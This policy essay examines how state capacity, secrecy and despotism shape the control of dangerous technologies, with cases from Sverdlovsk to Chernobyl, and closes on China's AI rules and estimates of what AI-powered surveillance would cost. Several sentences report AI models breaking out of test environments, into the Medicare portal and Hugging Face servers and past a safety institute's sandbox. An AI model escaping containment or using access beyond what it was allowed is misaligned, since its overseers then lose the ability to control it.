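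How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed. According to the newspaper Dawn, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, concluded that the government "was not directing this network". It also warned that investigators had not yet established how much officials knew or were involved. Mian suspects that Pakistan's leaders chose not to ask, so that they could deny everything if the United States produced evidence. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and the president pardoned him.

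A conventional measure of state capacity would not have revealed the danger, because the nuclear programme was one of the most capable parts of the Pakistani state. But nobody outside the programme had the power to scrutinise it. Mian wants parliamentary oversight, independent judges, whistleblowers and a free press. These restraints protect citizens from a despotic government, and here they would also have protected other countries from a government employee.

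Stronger states failed as well. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan, and the study that Mian reviews mainly blames weak export controls and Western suppliers who assumed that someone else would sell if they didn't. The United States was able to put pressure on Pakistan, and in April 1979 it cut off aid because of the enrichment programme. Nine months later it offered to waive the sanctions because it gave priority to getting Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

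### Aum Shinrikyo in a capable state

Japan in the 1990s had well-funded police and good laboratories, but the cult Aum Shinrikyo still made sarin, a nerve agent. On 27 June 1994 it released the gas in Matsumoto and killed eight people. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*, recounts that within a month local police had traced purchases of the raw materials to one of the cult's front companies.

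After a complaint about fumes near an Aum site, the police collected soil samples, and on 16 November 1994 the national police laboratory found traces of sarin in them. The attack on the Tokyo subway came 124 days later, on 20 March 1995. It killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000. The police had planned a major raid for 22 March.

*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the senior official who oversaw the investigation, explains the delay. Commanders worried about sending officers into a nerve gas plant and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. Only three prefectures' police forces had jurisdiction over the cult. The best investigators were in Tokyo, where Aum had committed no known crimes until it kidnapped a man in February. The police used that kidnapping to obtain their search warrant, since Japan outlawed the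 production and possession of sarin only after the subway attack. Six members of the Tokyo police were also Aum followers, so someone may have warned the cult.

Japan therefore had the information it needed but couldn't decide in time. A laboratory had already identified the poison and the place, so more surveillance of the public would have added little. Japan needed a rule about who takes charge when a threat crosses police boundaries. Such a rule costs much less than a network of cameras, and an outsider can easily check it.

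The case is still a poor argument that state capacity makes no difference. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports on a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed former cult members. It calls the policing "remarkably lax", but finds that occasional police action frightened the cult into shelving its weapons programmes several times. A state with no police in the area would not have caused even those interruptions.

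### Do failed states export danger?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which al-Qaeda planned from Afghanistan, many American officials came to see failed states as a leading threat to the rest of the world. *Weak States and Global Threats* (Patrick, 2006) found little evidence that this was true of failed states in general. It distinguishes a state's capacity to govern well from its will to do so, citing Mozambique as willing but lacking the means and Burma as able but unwilling. Training and equipment can help a government like Mozambique's, but they may do nothing to improve one like Burma's, or may make it better at repression.

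He also argues that international terrorists are often better off in a country that half works. Pakistan and Kenya offered them banks, telephones and airports as well as corrupt officials, while Somalia lacked police but offered little else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from his 2011 book, *Weak Links*, extends the comparison to 141 developing countries. Few of the weakest had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or were trying to get them, with North Korea and Pakistan the "glaring exceptions". Patrick saw more risk in "superficially strong" countries such as Russia, Iran and Syria, which could run a weapons programme but had gaps in how they governed it. Khan's business likewise relied on Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey, which had factories that could make the parts but weak export controls.

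This correction is persuasive for nuclear weapons, since building one takes money, industry and time. It has become less persuasive for terrorism. Patrick quoted the historian Walter Laqueur, who observed that hardly any terrorism happened in the world's 49 least developed countries. But by 2024 the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, accounted for about half of the world's deaths from terrorism, according to the Global Terrorism Index. The Sahel countries of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger are all on the least-developed list. Most of the victims lived in the region, however, which fits Patrick's view that weak states are mainly a danger to their own people.

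Drones have made some of these groups more dangerous. Jihadist groups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria have adapted cheap commercial drones to drop explosives. In Colombia, which has a far stronger state, a drone attack on a police helicopter killed at least 12 officers in August 2025. The drones are consumer goods that anyone can order, so armed groups have less need for lawless territory. A government's ability to protect its soldiers and police now depends partly on equipment, such as radio jammers, that many poor states lack.

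The evidence on armed groups and AI is thinner. Up to 2025, reports mostly described them using it for propaganda and translation, and people still flew most of their drones. Criminals had gone further. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Such an attacker can work from anywhere with an internet connection. If these attacks become common, weak states may matter less as hiding places and more as victims, because their hospitals and ministries have fewer people to defend them.

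### Hammond's X-ray glasses

Samuel Hammond thinks AI could weaken even rich and well-run governments. In the first of his 2023 essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he imagines that everyone suddenly has access to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Nobody has broken any locks, but every home and changing room has stopped being private. He sees three ways for society to respond:

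- People could change their culture and stop minding who sees them.
- They could adapt, with lead underwear and thicker walls.
- The government could ban the glasses, which means inspecting everyone's eyewear.

Hammond doubts that people would simply agree not to wear the glasses. Each person gains by wearing them whatever others do, so everyone ends up wearing a pair, even if they would all prefer a world without them.

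The glasses stand for AI, which can already pick out a person's outline from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal or work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. Hammond thinks this puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge". A state might restore order by watching everyone, or it might fail to adapt and lose its functions to private organisations. He would rather speed up defensive technology so that adaptation becomes the easiest of the three responses. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

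Better monitoring would not obviously weaken a state. Hammond himself cites research on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and telegraphs helped the federal bureaucracy grow by letting politicians monitor distant officials. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he says AI might affect liberal governments differently because private organisations adopt it faster and constitutions limit what officials may do with it. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, an American court still could not make defendants testify against themselves, but an employer might secretly analyse a video of a job interview. A despotic government has no such limits, so this argument gives little reason to expect AI to weaken one.

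The third essay, also for the Foundation for American Innovation, forecasts what happens if the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s regulators can no longer follow what companies do, the tax agency audits few people, and AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts. Private arbitrators and insurers take over much of this work. Neighbourhoods later buy their own drones and face-recognition cameras. In the 2040s the country would be a failed state except for scattered private cities and other small jurisdictions that still work.

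### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

Most of this is too far in the future to check, but Hammond also made predictions for 2024 to 2027. He expected several AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, and governments to rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal came closest to the first prediction, but OpenAI was running it on a research task and it was not spreading between computers. Governments have subsidised data centres, but private companies still own most of the computing behind frontier AI.

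He was right that Congress would be slow. By early December 2026, it still had not passed a law to halt dangerous models. But California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws, and the EU gave itself the power to withdraw a model from its market, so slowness at one level of government did not leave all the decisions to private companies. He was too optimistic in expecting the largest models of around 2030 to be easy to control. The British institute's warning in November gives little support for that expectation.

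His prediction about dependence looks strongest. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In 2026 Britain's testers needed the companies' permission to examine new models, and the US government learned about weaknesses in cryptography because two companies chose to report them.

A government can depend on a supplier without losing authority to it, as governments have long done when buying fighter jets from private companies. An assessor should ask whether an agency could switch to another model, whether its own staff can check the results, and what would stop working if the supplier refused a request. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration retaliated by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's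 products and labelling it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had been able to refuse the government, but it then sued in that government's own courts to challenge the retaliation.

### What firms still need from states

Hammond's critics can generalise from that lawsuit. An AI company needs courts to enforce its contracts and punish people who steal its models. It needs land for data centres, permission to build on it and a connection to the grid. It also needs protection from foreign spies and, in a war, from missiles. None of Hammond's private cities could easily supply all of this, and he accepts in his second essay that small independent jurisdictions tend to fall to stronger neighbours or merge with them.

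Hammond's own favourite example supports the critics. In New York, taxis went from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber. Hammond calls this a small change of regime, from a public commission to private platforms. But in 2018, after the companies had grown faster than the rules, the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers.

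Governments don't always catch up quickly. When xAI built a data centre in Memphis, it needed the local government's approval in principle, but it ran dozens of gas turbines for months before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

The reply is also weaker outside the countries where the companies are based. The British East India Company once had an army of more than 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. It always depended on a charter from London, and in 1858 Parliament took its territories away. But this was little help to the Indian rulers the company had defeated, because it did not depend on them. A weak state today may have similarly little power over an American or Chinese AI company. It has few customers to deny the company, no data centres to inspect and no court that could do the company much harm, so its best hope of restraining the company may be the government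 of another country.

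## Testing for failure through unchecked power

A state strong enough to control a dangerous technology can still manage it badly. In a despotic state, officials hide accidents, and people who bring bad news risk their careers or their freedom. The government can break a treaty in secret because no journalist or legislator is allowed to investigate. If the rulers back a reckless programme, nobody has the power to stop them. Locke worried about what an unrestrained ruler does to subjects. On this argument, such a ruler may also fail at the job Hobbes wanted a ruler to do, which is to keep people safe.

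### The dictator's information problem

A powerful ruler has trouble telling real supporters from frightened ones, because the more people fear a ruler, the more reason they have to fake support. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

Another economist, Timur Kuran, calls the faking "preference falsification". His *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the eastern European revolutions of 1989, uses ten imaginary people to explain why governments get so little warning of a revolt. Each person has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be protesting before they join.

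| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Society B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In society A, person 1 protests alone. One protester is 10 percent of the population, which is too few for anyone else to join. In society B, 10 percent is enough for person 2 to join, which leads person 3 to join, and the protest grows until it includes nine of the ten people. The two societies differ only in one person's private feelings, and a government counting its open opponents the day before the revolt would find one in each.

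Surveys in China suggest that the faking is common. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that over 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. They then gave some people a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a statement of support for the Party, and asked only how many statements each person agreed with. The difference between the two averages gives the share of people who support the Party without revealing any individual's view. By this method, support was between 50 and 70 percent.

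Officials have similar reasons to mislead their superiors. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million, and it took grain from villages as if the reports were true. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, and Mao Zedong dismissed him. Most estimates put the famine's death toll between 15 million and 45 million.

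Rulers know about this problem and try to get around it with secret police, petition offices and limited tolerance for complaints. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online and mainly removed posts that might bring people together to act. The leadership can learn about a corrupt mayor this way without letting the mayor's critics organise. Elected ministers also ignore unwelcome advice, as the Australian government did over Robodebt, but they can't stop an ombudsman or a newspaper from repeating it.

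### When AI learns from frightened people

Rulers can use AI to estimate what people think from millions of messages and records, without an election or a free press. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that this could make a ruler's mistakes worse. If people censor their own posts and officials inflate their figures, a model trained on this data will make a bad policy look popular and effective. The ruler then continues the policy, people become more careful about what they say, and the next round of data looks even better.

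More data does not solve this. If 60 percent of people support a policy but 90 percent say they do, a model given everyone's statements will wrongly estimate support at 90 percent, with high confidence.

Democracies have similar feedback loops, for example when software sends police back to the places where they have already made the most arrests. Farrell and colleagues also think AI damages democratic debate by spreading disinformation. But in a democracy, voters, courts and reporters can contradict the software, while a despotic ruler has silenced most such critics.

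The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical, and it applies best to data that people can fake. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because the official output figures were unreliable. AI could greatly improve such checks and help a ruler catch lying officials, and satellite images could expose an invented harvest. Kuran's problem is harder because person 2's movements and purchases may look the same in both societies until the day of the protest, so even a ruler with good AI might be surprised by a revolution.

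### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet government at first opposed the treaty but changed its position in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year.

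At about the same time, the Soviet Union set up a large new weapons programme to exploit discoveries such as recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many belonged to civilian ministries or to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organisation. The programme violated the treaty for nearly two decades, and other governments learned its full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

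The treaty was easy to cheat on because it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union also had no independent legislature to question Biopreparat's spending, and no newspaper that could print an employee's doubts.

American secrecy may have contributed too. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a US deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

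### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026). The wind carried the spores over the south of the city.

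Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days of the first symptoms unless the patient quickly gets the right antibiotics. The military did not tell local doctors about the leak, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the doctors might have saved more people if they had known. There was time to act, since the first death with a known date came six days after the leak. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, and at least 41 of the 66 deaths listed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) came after that day.

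The authorities blamed contaminated meat. They put up posters about it and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, confiscated the hospital records. Some of the response was still useful. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 47,000 people.

The story about meat held up surprisingly well abroad. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence of a leak, and he was sceptical. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount that Soviet doctors presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, and that Meselson told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He kept asking to investigate on the spot, and Russia let him in only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson and colleagues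 then put together evidence that the KGB had not managed to remove:

- **The victims.** The Russian government had a list of 68 names for compensating families. The team compared it with gravestones and interviewed relatives. Local pathologists had kept notes from 42 autopsies, which pointed to inhaled anthrax.
- **The place.** Of 66 patients whose daytime locations the team could work out, 60 had been in a narrow strip running four kilometres from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.
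- **The date.** Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on 2 April.
- **The wind.** Airport records had the wind blowing along the strip for most of that day. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the reports for the rest of April.
- **The animals.** Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

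These facts leave little room for the meat story, because illness from bad meat would not follow the path of the wind. They don't show what Compound 19 was doing. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research that the treaty allowed. American weapons experts thought that pounds of spores must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had defected, said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. His account makes a weapons factory the more likely explanation.

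The accident did not end the work either. Boris Yeltsin, the former Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk, later said that the head of the KGB ordered the facilities there scrapped, but that the laboratories moved to another region. Yeltsin had an interest in blaming others, but Wampler and Blanton confirm that a new plant opened at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which used a strain three times as lethal and could produce an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. In 1998 a senior Russian general was still denying that the leak had happened.

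### What the operators at Chernobyl did not know

The Soviet nuclear industry also kept warnings from the people who needed them. Control rods slow a reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In the Chernobyl design, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds. With nearly all the rods raised, pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly increase the reactor's power.

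Specialists had measured this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group reported in 1992 that the designers had told other organisations about it and promised changes. The designers did not make the changes before the accident, and the operators' instructions did not include the warning.

The operators also made mistakes on the night of 26 April 1986, running a test at very low power with far too few control rods in the core. But nobody had explained to them that the shutdown would work only with enough rods in the core. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The advisory group's first report, in 1986, had relied on Soviet information and mostly blamed the operators.

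The government also told the public too late. It delayed the evacuation of Pripyat and announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station that morning. May Day parades went ahead in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres away, and Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. Meanwhile, many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, many of them caused by that milk. Most patients survived, but a prompt warning about milk would have prevented many of the cancers.

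Poland's communist government did much better. Its Soviet ally had not given it the facts, so it learned of the radiation from its own monitoring stations and of the accident from foreign radio. On 29 April it began giving out protective iodine, which reached over 10 million children. A government without free elections could act fast once it had the facts and wanted to use them.

### Secrets that democracies kept

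American reactor operators missed a warning in much the same way. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling too early. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor wrote in 1978 that the same mistake could uncover the core at another plant, and asked for new instructions for operators. The company had not sent them by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made that mistake and about half the core melted. Seven months later, a presidential commission published a full account of the accident and the earlier warning.

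When the military is involved, democracies can be as secretive as the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American atomic bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost always without their informed consent. In a 1947 memo, officials told staff not to release papers on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A newsletter reported the injections in 1976 and a congressional subcommittee described them in 1986, but few people paid attention until Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients in 1993. President Bill Clinton then appointed a committee, which found nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974.

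In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The public knew about the crash but not how close it had come to causing a nuclear explosion. A government weapons engineer concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the engineer's memo through a freedom of information request, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013.

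| Secret | Years until the main facts were widely known | What brought them out |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk leak (1979) | 13 to 15 | The Soviet collapse, surviving autopsy records and foreign scientists |
| Reactor warning before Three Mile Island (1978) | 1 | An accident and a public inquiry |
| Plutonium injections (1945–47) | 46 to 48 | A reporter, then a government committee |
| Goldsboro bombs (1961) | 52 | A freedom of information request |

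The United States kept two of these secrets for over three times as long as the Soviet Union and Russia kept Sverdlovsk secret, so democracy doesn't guarantee quick disclosure. But the American secrets came out while the state that had kept them still existed, and Welsome and Schlosser did not have to defect to publish them. Nobody can measure the size of this advantage from a handful of cases, partly because the secrets that governments still keep can't be counted.

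The comparison also suggests looking at which part of a state will control a technology, because a civilian regulator and an army in the same country may have very different habits.

### Comparing many countries

Statistical studies support the argument only in part. Matthew Kahn (2005) examined natural disasters in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies also had fewer deaths. Persson and Povitkina (2017) found that democracy helped only where public institutions worked well. Where they worked badly, more people suffered in democracies than under authoritarian rule. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the inclusive state.

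The evidence on honest reporting is clearer. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official economic growth with satellite measurements of growth in night-time light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies exaggerate growth by about 35 percent, reporting a true rate of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. Some rulers may know the real figure and lie only to the public, so the study does not prove that they deceive themselves. Neither earthquakes nor growth figures are much like a secret laboratory, where a government has far more to hide.

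### China's rules for AI

China offers the best case for the other side, because its government began regulating AI early and can reach every large developer. Since March 2022, big platforms have had to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They give the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, key details and a self-assessment of the system, and update the entry when the system changes. A major update can trigger a security review, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). The regulator therefore sees some of the settings inside a system as well as its effects.

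Chatbots offered to the public have faced similar rules since August 2023. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test a model's answers with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes calls to overthrow the state.

The government has also planned for AI that escapes human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this planning to a September 2024 safety framework, which included the possibility that future AI might copy itself and seek power. Guidelines issued in May 2026 call for developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final decision. A third version of the framework followed that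 September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system. According to Zhou's (2026) report on the agency's press conference, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, officials will also review the rules regularly and push companies to report incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. These are plans, and China still had no single national AI law at the time, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The EU, often called slow, passed its AI law in 2024. China moves quickly on narrower rules, which a regulator can issue without a long public fight.

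Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that the essay does not call for slowing down.

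The essay is evidence against a crude version of the information problem, since a Party journal could hardly print worse news about a technology that the Party is promoting. Such news is easier to print, though, when the trouble happens abroad. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), an article on the journal's website, described how OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and blamed America's market-led approach. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has also dismissed some foreign warnings about AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

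Chinese models have the same weaknesses. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, and researchers can examine open-weight models. But The Straits Times found no Chinese proposal to place independent monitors inside AI companies. If the regulator's own reviews miss a problem, or if it stays quiet to protect a national champion, China has no opposition politicians or independent newspapers that can make the problem public.

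Some scholars doubt that any government can do this job. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law in democracies and authoritarian states alike, because an AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. This is a problem for software with no identifiable owner, but less of one for a chatbot company, because a court can fine its managers and a Chinese regulator can order them to suspend the service.

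### Speed against scrutiny in a real emergency

Covid-19 tested both sides of the argument in China. After officials hid the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. The system worked, but local officials were afraid of what hospitals would report. In December 2019, health officials in Wuhan had hospitals clear such reports with them first, so early cases did not go into the system. Police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues.

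Once the leadership accepted the danger, it closed off a city of 11 million people in January 2020 and kept deaths very low for almost three years. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials rigidly enforced the controls until protests spread across the country in November 2022, and Beijing then abruptly dropped most of them on 7 December. Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimate that about 1.9 million more people than usual died in the next two months, though they had to rely on university obituaries and internet searches because the official figures were so incomplete.

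Even so, China's death rate was well under half that of the United States, which had lost about 1.1 million people by then with less than a quarter of China's population. New Zealand, a democracy, also closed its borders quickly and had hardly any excess deaths in those years. Governments with the speed and reach to respond saved many lives, but they did not need to be despotic to do so.

Authoritarian states should have the greatest advantage in governing AI when the danger is already known and they only have to impose a rule, such as a test before release. Their advantage should be smallest when an engineer notices something strange and has to decide whether to tell anyone, as the doctors in Wuhan did. An assessor can look for a serious incident at a Chinese AI developer that Chinese authorities made public before anyone abroad found out, and then check whether the person who reported it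 kept their job.

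## Estimating what AI adds to surveillance and repression

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. They opened letters, listened to phone calls and followed suspects, and their files filled over 100 kilometres of shelves. The government still fell that year. AI can now do some of this work far more cheaply, but what a government gains depends on which part of the work was limiting it.

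### From camera to arrest

A government that wants to suppress opposition has to collect data, link it to particular people, interpret what those people are doing, and act on the result.

| Step | Who used to do it | What AI models can do | What still limits a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Informers, letter-openers, officers following suspects | Fairly little, since phones, cameras and card payments already produce the data | Access to private data |
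| Linking | Clerks searching card files | Match faces, number plates, names and accounts across databases | Separate record systems, mistaken matches |
| Interpreting | Analysts reading reports and listening to calls | Read messages in many languages, describe video, answer questions about both | Rare events, people who change their behaviour |
| Acting | Police, prosecutors, prison guards | Delete posts, issue fines, block travel, draft legal documents | Arrests and violence still need people |

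AI adds less to data collection than to any other part of surveillance. *I want the deal that the US government got* puts the number of surveillance cameras in the United States at about 70 million in 2018, and lists phone locations, card payments and social media records as other data that already exist. The missing part was a way to combine all this data and make sense of it.

Linking improved in the 2010s, when facial recognition became good enough to identify people on video. The biggest recent change is in interpreting. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that older video tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while newer ones let an officer search for almost anything by describing it in ordinary words. An officer can search for two men handing each other a bag, someone who has changed clothes several times in a day,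 or a car that repeatedly drives past the same spot. A European official told the newspaper that his country could now "look for behaviour, not objects".

Software can also carry out some punishments. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) predicts systems that would enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, notifying violators and fining them on the spot. Henan's health codes were a simple version, since a red code kept people off trains without a police officer at every station.

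Rulers still need people to make arrests, and they have trouble trusting those people. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that dictators tend to promote loyal officials over capable ones, because capable ones could lead a coup, and that this leaves the state badly run. AI might help by watching the officials, for example by detecting a change in someone's spending or meetings, or it might replace them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, worries about how this would affect officials who quietly delay bad orders or leak them to the press. A government could therefore use AI to make its police more obedient long before machines could do their job.

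### The price of watching every American camera

In March 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras and a model that looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. He also assumed that each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process images and text) and that a million tokens cost $0.10, which he gave as the price of a fairly good open-weight model.

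Over the 31,536,000 seconds in a year, each camera would produce 3,153,600 frames, or about 3.15 billion tokens. At Patel's price, processing these would cost $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion for all the cameras. That is a little over $90 per American, less than the $140 a year that Bostrom imagined for monitoring one person, though his figure also covered the equipment.

If human guards did the work instead, each watching 50 screens, the country would need two million guards on duty at any moment. Covering one post day and night takes nearly five full-time workers, so the country would have to employ almost ten million people. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $490 billion a year, more than fifteen times as much as the AI.

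Patel's total changes a lot with his assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22.1 billion |
| One frame per minute | $5.3 billion |
| One frame per second | $315 billion |
| 258 tokens per frame | $8.1 billion |
| The model writes a 50-token note on every frame, at $0.40 per million tokens | $37.8 billion |
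| The model skips frames in which nothing moves, leaving a tenth of them | $3.2 billion |
| A better model at $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |

The frame rate has the largest effect on what the system could detect. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in the ten seconds between frames, so a camera on a street corner might capture them once and would probably miss a bag changing hands. Recording one frame per second would fix much of this, but it would cost ten times as much. If a cheap motion detector then discarded nine frames in ten, the total would return to $31.5 billion. Patel's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for a system that monitors people fairly closely, although the system he describes would miss a lot.

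His price was realistic too. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, a small model that can read images, at $0.05 per million input tokens. Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. By default, Google's Gemini models then counted a frame of video as 258 tokens. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens.

Patel also claims that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, so the bill would be $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. Past prices support this for text. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, about a nineteenfold fall per year. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

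But these falls started from high prices, and a model that already costs a few cents per million tokens has less room to get cheaper. The price of Google's cheapest model rose from about $0.04 per million tokens in October 2024 to $0.10 in July 2025, because each new version could do more. Surveillance needs only a fixed level of ability, so the relevant price is the price of that level, which may not keep falling tenfold.

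Patel writes that by 2030 it might cost less to understand what is happening in every part of the country than to remodel the White House. In December 2025, President Trump put the cost of the new White House ballroom at about $400 million.

| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $31.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
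| Tenfold | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |

A threefold fall in cost each year would be enough. Even if the cost didn't fall, a government that badly wanted the system could pay for it, since American states and cities already spend well over $100 billion a year on police.

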